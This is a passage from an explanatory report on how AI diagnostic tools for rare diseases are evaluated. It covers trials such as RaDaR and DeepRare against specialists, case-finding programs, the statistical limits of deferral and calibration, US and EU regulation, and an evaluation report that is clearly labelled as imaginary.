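With p = 19.1% and n = 465, the interval is 19.1% plus or minus 3.6 points. It describes liteOdyssey's accuracy on patients like those the network sees, whichever diseases they have. Researchers could also pool patients by prevalence band, age or affected organ. For a group of 100 patients with a 20% success rate, the interval would be about plus or minus 8 points.

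The pooled figure can't show whether a system is reliable for some diseases and useless for others. Suppose one system always recognises a fifth of the diseases and never the rest, while another has a one-in-five chance with every patient. Both would score about 20% on a cohort with one patient per disease. A doctor would much prefer the first system, provided somebody had identified which diseases it recognises. To tell the two apart, researchers need at least two patients with the same disease. The first system would get both patients right for 20% of diseases, and the second for only 4%.

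A single well-represented disease can also distort the pooled figure, as neurofibromatosis type 1 did in the Phenopacket Store. ReNU syndrome accounts for 4.9% of the 515 patients, and liteOdyssey raised Recall@1 across the whole group by 3.7 points. Teaching the model to recognise only ReNU syndrome could in principle have produced a larger gain. A per-disease average would show whether the improvement came from this one disease.

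### DeepRare against five specialists

*AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* reports that the developers of DeepRare, the language-model system that outscored other programs on public test sets, also compared it with five physicians who had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare and the physicians were given the same 163 cases, each described by a list of standard symptom terms. The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools.

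DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. It included the right disease in its first five suggestions in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about −1 to 20 points for the 10-point gap and about 3 to 23 points for the 13-point gap. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, because both sides worked on the same cases. But neither analysis accounts for how the results might differ with other physicians, and five people are a small sample of rare-disease specialists.

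The format probably favoured the software. DeepRare's developers designed it to work with lists of terms, but specialists given only a list cannot talk to the patient, examine them or choose the next test, as they normally would. Neither this article nor RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) explains how the team chose the 163 cases. That choice could have affected the gap, for example if the cases had unusually complete symptom lists or resembled the solved cases in DeepRare's database.

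Specialists also reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions did not include the right disease. RARE Daily reports that the most common errors were giving too much weight to nonspecific symptoms and confusing diseases that look alike. Factual errors were uncommon.

An earlier program, PhenoBrain, also beat physicians on average, but its advantage depended on the specialty. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* compared it with 50 physicians on hospital patients from five departments. PhenoBrain had the right disease in its first three suggestions for 61.3% of patients, against 46.8% for the physicians working alone and 51.1% when they had external assistance. In nephrology, PhenoBrain scored 53.3% and the unassisted physicians 23.3%. In cardiology, PhenoBrain scored 40.0% and the physicians 58.3%. Judging from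 the scores, each department appears to have had only 15 patients, so the gaps within departments are uncertain.

### The RaDaR trial

Comparing a program with a doctor doesn't show what happens when the doctor uses the program. Chen and colleagues tested physicians' use of RaDaR, their rare-disease language model, in a randomised trial. In January 2026, they recruited 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals through social media. The physicians worked in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology, and half had four years' experience or less.

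The trial used 50 cases of confirmed rare disease from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Chen and colleagues ended each record just before the diagnosis or a decisive test and divided the cases into ten sets of five.

1. The researchers grouped the physicians by department and experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. Physicians in the internet group could not use any language model.
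2. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty without help.
3. The physician then diagnosed the same five cases again with the assigned help and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
4. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing who had used RaDaR. They also accepted a closely related diagnosis.

Seventy-six physicians finished.

| Measure | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
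|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis in every five cases, without taking more time. The analysis excluded physicians who dropped out. If the two groups started with 42 physicians each, six left the RaDaR group and two left the other. Even if all six had got every case wrong, the RaDaR group would still have averaged about 42%, so the dropouts can't explain the result.

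The trial doesn't show that RaDaR is better than the general language models that many doctors can already use, because the comparison group could not use them. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between departments or levels of experience, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

The physicians may also have passed over some of RaDaR's correct suggestions. On a larger set of 211 patients from the same hospital, RaDaR alone included the right disease in its first five suggestions for 66.9%, compared with the 49.4% that physicians reached with its help. The cases and scoring rules differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

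### Overconfidence and automation bias

Physicians using RaDaR were right more often than those using the internet, but they were also much more confident when they were wrong. Based on the percentages in the table, 60 of the RaDaR group's 180 answers (33%) were confident but wrong, compared with 39 of the internet group's 200 (about 20%).

Chen and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, which measures how far a physician's confidence was from the result. They converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and scored each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A physician who rated their confidence 4 out of 5, or 0.75 when converted, would have an error of 0.25 after a correct answer and 0.75 after a wrong one. The average error was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result on accuracy.

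Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Chen and colleagues name it as a risk, but the trial did not measure it. One way to measure it would be to count how often physicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. The RaDaR group got only about 24 of its 180 answers right without help, so it had few to abandon.

A recent study by Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, also suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgment even when new clinical information shows that it is wrong. In an interview for *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026), Viñas predicted that such errors would be harder to spot in rare diseases, where the evidence is thinner.

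### What written cases leave out

A randomised trial on written cases is good evidence that a tool changes doctors' answers. Both groups in the RaDaR trial got the same cases, so the improvement must have come from the tool or from how doctors reacted to it. But the trial left out four parts of ordinary practice.

- **Common diseases.** Every patient in the trial had a rare disease, and the physicians had joined a study of rare-disease diagnosis. They never had to decide whether a tired patient had an inherited disorder or needed more sleep.
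- **Incomplete records.** The cases came from a leading hospital, whose doctors had already ordered informative tests. A family doctor's notes may contain only a few lines about each visit.
- **Referral.** A doctor who can't name the disease but sends the patient to the right specialist has done well. In the trial, this would have counted as a failure.
- **Outcomes.** The answers affected no patient. The trial could not show whether RaDaR would lead to faster treatment, or to unnecessary tests after a confident mistake.

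A larger trial may answer a few of these questions. A registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026) describes a plan for 150 physicians at 13 Chinese hospitals, including some in Tibet and Qinghai, to work both with and without a rare-disease AI. They will again use a library of prepared cases. The researchers intend to measure accuracy and the quality of each physician's plan for further tests, and expected to finish collecting their main results in December 2026. Chen and colleagues argue that a randomised trial in routine care could take years because rare-disease patients are scarce and take a long time to diagnose.

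### Looking back through patients' records

Chen and colleagues also tested RaDaR on the records of 113 patients from two Beijing hospitals to see whether it could have suggested the diagnosis earlier. They gave it everything in a patient's record up to the first visit, then up to the second, and so on. Each time, they asked it for up to ten possible diseases. They compared the visit at which the right disease first appeared with the visit at which a doctor first wrote it down or ordered a test specific to it.

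RaDaR identified the disease before doctors suspected it for 61.1% of patients, at the same visit for 25.7%, and not at all for 13.3%. On average, it was 1.6 visits or 1.9 months ahead of the doctors. That lead was about 4% of the average 46 months between first symptoms and a doctor's suspicion, 40 of which had passed before patients reached these hospitals. RaDaR might save more time if doctors used it earlier, but the records would then contain less information.

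The comparison counts RaDaR's correct suggestions but does not penalize the wrong ones. A doctor who received ten suggestions at every visit would have had to consider many wrong diseases before the right one appeared, and might have ordered tests for some of them. All 113 patients had rare diseases, so the study could not measure false alarms in people without one.

Such studies have looked promising for years. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, found that in 50 of 93 cases an earlier program, Ada DX, listed the right disease among its first five suggestions before doctors had diagnosed it.

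### Programs that search for undiagnosed patients

Doctors query DeepRare and RaDaR about individual patients, while case-finding programs scan the records of everyone in a hospital or practice and flag people who may have an undiagnosed disease. *RESCUE*, a 2026 paper describing one such program, argues that the main obstacle to diagnosis is often recognising who needs a genetic test, since most people who could benefit never see a geneticist.

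ThinkRare, already in use at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario in Canada, applies expert-written rules to the hospital's electronic records and alerts the care team, who decide whether to refer the child. The CHEO Research Institute, which developed it, reports that doctors have referred 41 flagged children for genetic testing and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. Spichak reports 21 diagnoses, which implies that about 30 children had results, nine of them without a diagnosis. The 95% interval around 70% would then be about 52% to 83%. The University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids* reported an earlier figure of 71%, compared with about a third for children referred in the usual way.

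The higher rate suggests that ThinkRare's alerts are worth following up, but it doesn't mean that the program finds most of the children it should. The 70% covers only flagged children whom doctors then chose to refer. Measuring missed cases would require testing a sample of the children the program did not flag. Its rules may pick out only the clearest cases, and one of its developers told Spichak that it finds the "low-hanging fruit". Another said that the hospital's data are worse for children who are not white or who live in rural areas, so the program may miss more of them. According to *RESCUE*, the rules are also hard to use elsewhere because they depend on one hospital's coding system.

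False alerts become a larger problem when a program scans every patient. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have an undiagnosed rare disease, and a program flags 60% of those 100 and 5% of the rest. It would flag 60 patients correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about one alert in nine would be right.

For this reason, figures from a selected sample can mislead. *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* describes PheIndex, which flagged 1,088 of 93,154 newborns as possibly having a genetic disorder. A chart review put its sensitivity (the share of affected children it flags) at 90% and its specificity (the share of unaffected children it does not flag) at 97%. But a specificity of 97% across all the newborns would have produced more than 2,700 false positives, so that figure must describe only the reviewed charts. The same may be true of the 90% sensitivity.

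Case-finding programs also tend to cover few diseases. MendelScan, a British program for family doctors' records, turns published diagnostic criteria into computer rules. In *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022) ran it on the records of 68,705 patients, and a doctor reviewed every patient it flagged. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (2026) tested 42 sets of rules for 34 diseases, about 0.5% of the rare diseases in Orphanet's catalogue. With so few diseases, researchers can check each rule separately, which they can't do for a system that covers thousands.

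### Returning to unsolved cases

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study by the company, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard University in which the language model o3 Deep Research reviewed 376 cases in which DNA sequencing had not led to a diagnosis. The model received each patient's symptom terms and a filtered list of genetic variants, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. At least two researchers reviewed each candidate explanation. A finding counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it and the clinical team had told the family.

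| Group | Cases | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with brain development | 100 | 10 (10.0%) |
| Nerve and muscle disease | 61 | 4 (6.6%) |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 (1.0%) |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 (13.3%) |
| All | 376 | 18 (4.8%) |

One of the 18 was a 27-year-old woman whose muscles had begun to weaken when she was nine. In another case, the model flagged a possible deletion on chromosome 22 that was not in the list of variants, and further sequencing confirmed it. Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, meaning the diagnosis had already been made but was missing from the records the team used. Excluding these leaves 11 new diagnoses, a yield of 2.9%.

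This study comes closest to showing a benefit for patients, since families received diagnoses. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of those diagnoses experts would have found by looking again without the model. It produced about one diagnosis for every 21 cases, and the researchers did not measure the time spent on false leads, the cost, or any change in the patients' care. Nobody knows how many of the other 358 cases had a diagnosis that the model missed.

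On cases that doctors had already solved, the model gave the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions. It gave the right diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 patients with nerve and muscle disease. These results can't be compared directly with the 4.8%, because some unsolved cases may have no genetic cause or involve a gene not yet linked to a disease.

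### How the clinic results compare with benchmarks

The clearest conflict between results comes from liteOdyssey, which raised Recall@1 by 33 points (from 26.5% to 59.3%) on 1,243 public cases but by less than 4 points on the 465 held-out patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. The network's cases were harder by design, since other doctors had already failed to diagnose them, and the two tests used different versions of GPT-5. Data leakage through the databases that liteOdyssey consults may also have raised its scores on the public cases. Any of these could explain the difference, and the study did not separate their effects.

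DeepRare also did worse in hospitals, at least when a rival team, Chen and colleagues, tested it on 273 patients from three in China. Their figures imply that its first five suggestions included the right disease for about 32%, 37% and 63% of patients at the three hospitals, compared with 78.5% in the contest with specialists. Chen and colleagues could not use one of DeepRare's tools and had only part of its database of solved cases. They also found that errors in converting the records into symptom terms accounted for some of the gap, and a hospital that extracted the terms automatically might have the same problem. CGTN (2026) reported in February that Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, where some of DeepRare's developers work, was testing it internally, and China Daily (2026) reported plans for real-world validation.

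RaDaR did not show the same drop. Its first five suggestions included the right disease for 42.5% of patients in published cases that stopped before any diagnostic tests, and for 70.3% in published cases that stopped just before the final diagnosis. On records from the four hospitals, it scored between 48.1% and 84.1%. Those records ran up to the first mention of the diagnosis, so they could include test results and were more like the published cases that stopped just before the final diagnosis. RaDaR's scores therefore seem to depend more on how much of the investigation a record covers than on whether it comes from a journal or a hospital.

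## Deciding whether a system is ready for use

None of the 15 studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed followed new patients to see whether a system's suggestions led to earlier diagnoses, and no outside group had repeated any of the results. Hospitals and regulators still have to decide whether doctors should use these systems, usually with little evidence on rare diseases.

A test set that doesn't include a disease can't show how a system handles it, but waiting for evidence on every disease isn't realistic. In a country of ten million people, fewer than ten would have any given ultra-rare disease, and even ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. A regulator who insisted on proof for each disease would keep out good systems along with bad ones. Hospitals can reasonably ask for evidence about groups of rare diseases, about false alarms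 among patients like their own, and about whether the system's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What each mistake costs

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for software makers, warns that doctors can rely too much on automated advice. They may follow a wrong suggestion, or they may fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

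A diagnostic program can give false reassurance. If it lists only five common causes of a low platelet count for a patient who has MYH9 disease, the doctor may stop looking, especially if the hospital introduced the program as a tool for finding rare diseases.

A confident wrong suggestion can lead to genetic tests for the patient and then relatives, and to counselling about a disease nobody in the family has. Jiang and colleagues examined 58 confident wrong answers from their phenotype retriever, the simple program that matches a patient's signs to stored disease descriptions. In 41 cases, the suggested disease was unrelated to the real one on every measure they used. In another 15, the test for the suggested disease would probably also have found the real cause.

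Even then, a family could get bad advice. In seven of those 15 cases, one of the two diseases was dominant and the other recessive. One patient had the recessive form of Robinow syndrome, which affects the skeleton, and the retriever suggested the dominant form. Parents of a child with a recessive disease usually have a one-in-four chance of having another affected child with each pregnancy, while the risk for a dominant disease depends on whether a parent has it too.

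Keeping the software out can also harm patients. Nguyen and colleagues put the average diagnostic delay at four to eight years, during which patients go through unnecessary tests and may get worse without treatment. Doctors in the RaDaR trial diagnosed more rare-disease cases correctly with the software than without it, so a hospital that refused such a tool might leave some patients undiagnosed.

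A hospital can weigh these harms by deciding how many needless tests it would accept to find one patient with the disease. If it would accept nine, an alert is worth following when at least one in ten is right. It might accept many more for a cheap blood test and fewer for a muscle biopsy. A tool may meet this standard for some users and not others, because a larger share of its alerts will be right when the disease is more common among their patients.

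### The same tool in two populations

Suppose a disease is about as common as MYH9 disease, affecting 1 person in 20,000, and a tool flags 90% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result for 99% of people who don't (its specificity). The table compares using the tool in the general population with using it in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 20 has the disease.

| | General population | Specialist clinic |
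|---|---|---|
| People checked | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 19,999 | 19 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.4% | 83% |

The tool finds 90 patients in each setting, but it raises about 222 false alerts for each correct one in the general population and about one for every five correct ones in the clinic. A hospital that accepts up to nine needless tests per diagnosis should use the tool in the clinic but not to screen the public.

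This calculation is quicker with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. In the clinic the odds start at 1 to 19 and become 90 to 19. In the general population they start at 1 to 19,999 and become about 1 to 222.

The clinic figure may be too high, because it assumes the same specificity in both places. Patients in a specialist clinic who don't have MYH9 disease often have something that resembles it, such as Alport syndrome. If the tool's specificity there were 90%, it would raise 190 false alerts, and only 32% of its alerts would be correct.

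How much a doctor can conclude when there is no alert also depends on how well the tool has been tested. With 90% sensitivity, a clinic patient without an alert has about a 0.5% chance of having the disease, down from 5% before the check. If the tool finds only 20% of patients with the disease, that chance is 4.1%, barely lower than before. When nobody has tested a tool on a disease, its sensitivity could be anywhere between 20% and 90%, or lower, so a doctor shouldn't take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease.

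Most collections contain few rare diseases, so an obvious proposal is to fill test sets with rare cases. This solves one problem, which is finding enough patients to measure sensitivity. For a disease that affects one person in 20,000, finding 100 patients at random would mean sampling two million people, so researchers have to seek such patients out.

A test set made up entirely of rare cases can't measure false alarms. A program that answered "MYH9 disease" for everybody would score 100% on a set of MYH9 patients. Recall@k on a broader set of rare diseases has the same weakness, because the set still leaves out patients with common illnesses or nothing seriously wrong.

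Measuring false alarms requires ordinary patients, preferably everyone who came to a clinic over some period. If about 300 unaffected patients produced no false alarms, that would support a specificity of at least 99%. In screening the general population, the tool's specificity would have to be about 99.9955% for half of all alerts to be right, and showing this would require roughly 67,000 unaffected people with no false alarms.

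Covering many diseases makes false alarms harder to control. A program that checked separately for each of the 6,527 diseases in Orphanet's catalogue, with 99% specificity for each, would raise about 65 false alarms per healthy person. Diagnostic systems avoid this by returning a short ranked list. But they always rank some disease first, so a doctor needs to know when to take the first suggestion seriously.

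### A limit on what deferral can achieve

A system can endorse its first suggestion when its confidence is high and otherwise defer to a person. Its coverage is the share of patients for whom it endorses an answer. In their August 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues used a simple counting argument to show that there is a limit to how accurate the endorsed answers can be.

Among eight small models, the best gave the right first suggestion for 4.6% of patients with diseases that affect fewer than 10 people per million. At that rate, a system would be right for 46 of every 1,000 such patients. If it endorsed its answers for 100 of them (10% coverage), then with the best possible confidence score, those 100 would include all 46 correct answers. The other 54 would still be wrong, so accuracy among the endorsed answers could not exceed 46%.

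In general, if a system is right for a share p of cases and endorses a share c, then

accuracy of endorsed answers ≤ min(1, p/c).

For endorsed answers to reach an accuracy of τ at coverage c, the share p of these patients that the system is right for must be at least τ × c. A hospital that wants 80% accuracy at 10% coverage needs a system that is right for at least 8% of these patients. Better confidence scores can't lower this minimum, because they only affect which of the system's existing answers are endorsed.

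At 10% coverage, the limit ranged from 7% to 46% for the eight small models, and their actual results were lower. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 4.6%, reported such similar confidence for different patients that its own rule could separate out only 8% of them. The rule accepted the model's answers for the other 92%, and 5% of those answers were right.

The limit matters less for stronger models. The DeepSeek-V4 configurations were right for 15.8% to 22.4% of patients in this band, so perfect accuracy was possible at 10% coverage. But a system can meet the condition and still miss the target. The limit for Llama-3.1-8B also rises to 100% at 2% to 3% coverage, but only about 11% of the answers it endorsed at that coverage were right.

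A hospital can count a case as a success if the right disease is among the first five suggestions, provided the doctor reads all five. Then p becomes Recall@5, which was 8.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the limit at 10% coverage rises to 84%. With a target of 50%, the calculation rules out four of the eight small models, compared with all eight when only the first suggestion counts. However, the doctor has more wrong diseases to consider.

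### Choosing the confidence signal

The obvious measure of confidence is the score of the top candidate. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the top two candidates worked much better for programs that match signs to diseases. The reason is that a score mixes two things,

score = level shared by all candidates for this patient + how well this candidate fits.

The score level shared by all of a patient's candidate diseases depends heavily on how much the doctor wrote down. A patient with 15 recorded signs will match many diseases on several of them, so every candidate scores high. Suppose that patient's top two diseases score 9.1 and 9.0, while the top two for a patient with four recorded signs score 5.0 and 2.5. Ranking the answers by top score would put the first patient's higher, even though the two leading diseases are almost tied. Ranking by the gap between the top two scores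 removes the shared level and would put the second patient's answer higher.

The researchers tested this on Exomiser without DNA data. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of 939 patients with diseases in the lower band. Among the 10% of patients with the widest gaps, it was right for 29.0% (95% interval about 18% to 43%). The top score could not identify a top 10%, because 228 patients tied for the highest score. Depending on how the researchers broke the tie, between 0% and 4.3% of the selected answers were right.

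The difference was larger for the study's own retriever, where 81.0% of the answers endorsed using the gap were right, compared with 45.8% of those endorsed using the top score. These percentages are uncertain because the patients' records and the disease descriptions share sources. Under the strictest correction for that overlap, only 12.3% of the answers endorsed using the gap were right. That is still more than double the retriever's 5.2% accuracy across all patients under the same correction, but no hospital could rely on answers that are wrong about seven times out of eight.

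The records were also unusually complete because experts had compiled them after the diagnosis. When the researchers deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's signs, the retriever's accuracy on endorsed answers fell from 82.8% to 62.4%.

The gap can mislead when the right disease is missing from the program's catalogue, a weakness that matters for rare diseases. Every candidate may fit badly, but the least bad one can still be well ahead of the next. A low top score might reveal the problem, but the gap doesn't show how low the scores are. Every patient in the rare-disease test had a disease on the retriever's list, so Jiang and colleagues tested this on a search for scientific articles. They deleted articles at random until some queries had no right answer left. The gap was the worst of three signals for detecting those queries, though it was still better than the top score at showing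 whether the first result was right.

A hospital also can't assume that the gap will work for any particular program. LIRICAL reports its ranking as both likelihood ratios and probabilities. The gap was a slightly better signal than the top score for the likelihood ratios but a much worse one for the probabilities, because most top probabilities were so close to 1 that the differences disappeared. Jiang and colleagues proved that scores alone can't show which signal is better, so someone has to test both signals on patients with known diagnoses.

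Deferral can also disadvantage patients whose records are short. Of 217 patients with one or two recorded signs, none received an endorsed answer, compared with about a quarter of those with more than 15 signs. But the retriever's first suggestion was right for 19.4% of these 217 patients, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven signs. People at a first appointment, or whose doctor records little, would rarely get an endorsed answer, even when the system's first suggestion was right.

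How the screen shows a deferral also matters. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors missed more diagnoses when software withheld its prediction than when they had no software, because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Jiang and colleagues propose showing every doctor the ranked list and using the endorsement only as an extra mark.

### Why a guarantee takes so many patients

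A hospital may want a guarantee that at least 80% of endorsed answers will be right. The usual method is calibration, in which developers use patients with known diagnoses to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among endorsed answers below 20%, with some allowance for chance, and then apply that threshold to new patients.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that such a promise would require about 2,660 endorsed patients. If the system endorses 10% of patients, the test would need 26,600 patients with diseases in the study's lower prevalence band. The Phenopacket Store has 4,780 such patients.

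The number is so large because the retriever barely beats the target. About 81% of its endorsed answers were right, only one percentage point above 80%. To tell those two figures apart with 90% confidence takes roughly

1.28² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² ≈ 2,600

endorsed patients, where 1.28 is the number of standard errors that 90% confidence requires and 0.01 is the one-point difference. A weaker promise is much cheaper. Jiang and colleagues estimate that 70% accuracy would take about 50 endorsed patients, or 500 in total, and 60% about 20, or 200 in total. A hospital could decide that a guarantee of 60% is enough when the next step is a blood test.

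These figures treat patients with the same disease as independent, although their results tend to be similar. Allowing for this, Jiang and colleagues estimate that their 939 patients provided only as much information as about 268 to 322 independent patients.

Calibration also assumes that future patients will resemble those used to set the threshold. To test this, the researchers repeatedly left some diseases out of the calibration set and checked the threshold on patients with those diseases. Errors exceeded the promised rate in 11% to 44% of these trials, depending on the setting, compared with 13% to 23% when they divided patients at random. The method was therefore unreliable in both cases, but its highest failure rate was about double for unfamiliar diseases. Real clinics regularly see diseases that no calibration set includes, and Jiang and colleagues say that their own thresholds carry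 no guarantee for new patients.

### What US and EU rules ask for

US rules depend on whether software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
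4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued a revised interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The law firm Cooley describes the 6 January version in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The FDA lists software that matches a patient's information to peer-reviewed articles as an example of a non-device program, provided that it meets the exemption's fourth criterion. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, even if it offers only one diagnosis, as long as the alternatives are highly improbable and a professional makes the final decision. Programs that analyse photographs of faces or lists of DNA variants remain devices, which probably includes GestaltMatcher,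 and DeepRare when it uses genetic data.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe their data well enough for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. It gives subgroups, disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity as examples. It also recommends describing validation results so that doctors can identify groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. For a rare-disease system, this would mean stating which diseases had no test patients.

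The advice isn't binding, though, and this part of the guidance sets no minimum number of patients or level of accuracy for any group. A maker could apparently follow it by admitting that it hadn't tested its system on any ultra-rare diseases. On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The law firm Sheppard Mullin sees January's changes as a significant shift in the agency's approach (*“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

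The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these requirements, including those on data, to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of technical standards, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

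Article 10 of the Act, which covers data, requires providers to look for, prevent and correct biases likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to discrimination. A face-matching program that does worse for African patients would clearly raise this issue. A program that misses most ultra-rare diseases might too, since its errors affect health, but a provider could argue that this is a general lack of accuracy rather than a bias.

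A new Article 4a helps developers check for such differences by allowing them to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion protects patients, but it could make it harder to repeat the check on the same people after a software update.

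Two other provisions make the effect of the 2028 date uncertain. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law, including the medical device regulations, already gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. The Act's high-risk rules also won't apply to a system that was on the market before August 2028 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore still be using a system in 2031 that never had to meet the Act's data requirements.

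### A worked evaluation report

Neither set of rules specifies a format for reporting performance on rare diseases. The example below shows one way to do it, using an imaginary system, imaginary hospitals and made-up numbers.

The system reads a referral letter and clinic notes and suggests up to five diseases. The hospital plans to use it in a genetics clinic that sees 2,000 new patients a year. Before any testing of the system, the clinic's doctors decided that at least one in three endorsed suggestions would have to be right to justify the follow-up tests. Doctors may not use the system to rule out a disease.

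The system's makers publish a list of the 3,500 diseases it can name, which omits about 3,000 diseases in Orphanet's catalogue. Evaluators tested recognition on 1,000 patients with confirmed rare diseases from four hospitals that had supplied no training data. All the patients were diagnosed after the system's training ended, and the evaluators cut off each record just before the first mention of the disease or a decisive test.

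| Prevalence | Diseases on the list | Diseases tested | Patients | Recall@1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 per million | 350 | 130 | 300 | 50% | 44–56% |
| 1 to 9 per million | 150 | 100 | 300 | 30% | 25–35% |
| Fewer than 1 per million | 2,300 | 220 | 300 | 12% | 9–16% |
| Not recorded | 700 | 60 | 100 | 10% | 6–17% |

Nearly 3,000 of the 3,500 diseases had no test patient, so the hospital can treat the figures as estimates for each band but not for any one disease. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if patients with the same disease were independent. If the correlation within a disease were 0.55, as Jiang and colleagues found for their retriever, the 300 patients with 100 diseases in the second row would provide about as much information as 143 independent patients, and the interval for that row would widen to 23–38%.

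To test the system on unfamiliar diseases, the makers left some diseases out of training but kept their descriptions in the search index. Of the 1,000 test patients, 200 had one of these diseases. The system ranked the right disease first for 15% of these patients (interval 11–21%), compared with 32% of the other 800. The two groups had a similar mix of prevalence bands, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

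The false alarm test used 2,000 consecutive referrals to the clinic. When the evaluators checked the diagnoses a year later, 200 patients had a confirmed rare disease. Some of the other 1,800 may have had an undiagnosed one, so the count of false alarms could be slightly too high.

The system endorses its first suggestion when the gap to the second exceeds a threshold, which the evaluators set using different patients. Its first suggestion was right for 80 of the 2,000 referrals, so p was 4%. It endorsed 100 suggestions (5% coverage), of which at most 80 could have been right. Of these 100, 50% were right (interval 40–60%). Even the lower end of the interval is above the clinic's minimum of one in three.

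Of the 50 wrong endorsements, 32 were for patients with no confirmed rare disease and 18 were for patients with a different rare disease from the one suggested. Three of those 18 had a disease that isn't on the system's list. Only four of the 100 endorsements named a disease that affects fewer than one person in a million, and one of those four was right. The evaluators therefore told the hospital to switch off endorsements for diseases that rare and show those suggestions as unverified.

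No patient with fewer than three recorded signs received an endorsement. For these patients the screen shows the full list with the note "too little information to judge", so that doctors don't read a missing endorsement as good news. The evaluators also reported results by age and ancestry. Only 40 of the 2,000 patients were of African ancestry, and they received two endorsements, too few to judge accuracy for that group.

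The evaluators approved the system for the genetics clinic only. Among 10,000 patients seen by family doctors, perhaps 50 would have an undiagnosed rare disease. If the system performed as it did in the clinic, it would endorse the right disease for 12 or 13 of them and a wrong one for about 180 people. Roughly one endorsement in 16 would be right, far below the minimum.

After release, the clinic records each suggestion, what the doctor did about it and the diagnosis a year later. It also reviews 100 randomly chosen patients a year who received no endorsement, to look for missed diseases. The clinic receives about 25 endorsements a quarter. If seven or fewer are right, it suspends endorsements, since that would happen only about 2% of the time if accuracy were still 50%. If accuracy had dropped to 30%, the clinic would detect the drop in only about half of quarters. Ten clinics that pooled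 their results would have about 250 endorsements a quarter and would almost certainly detect it. The makers must tell the clinic before they change the language model or the disease descriptions, and the evaluators then repeat both tests on patients diagnosed since the last round.
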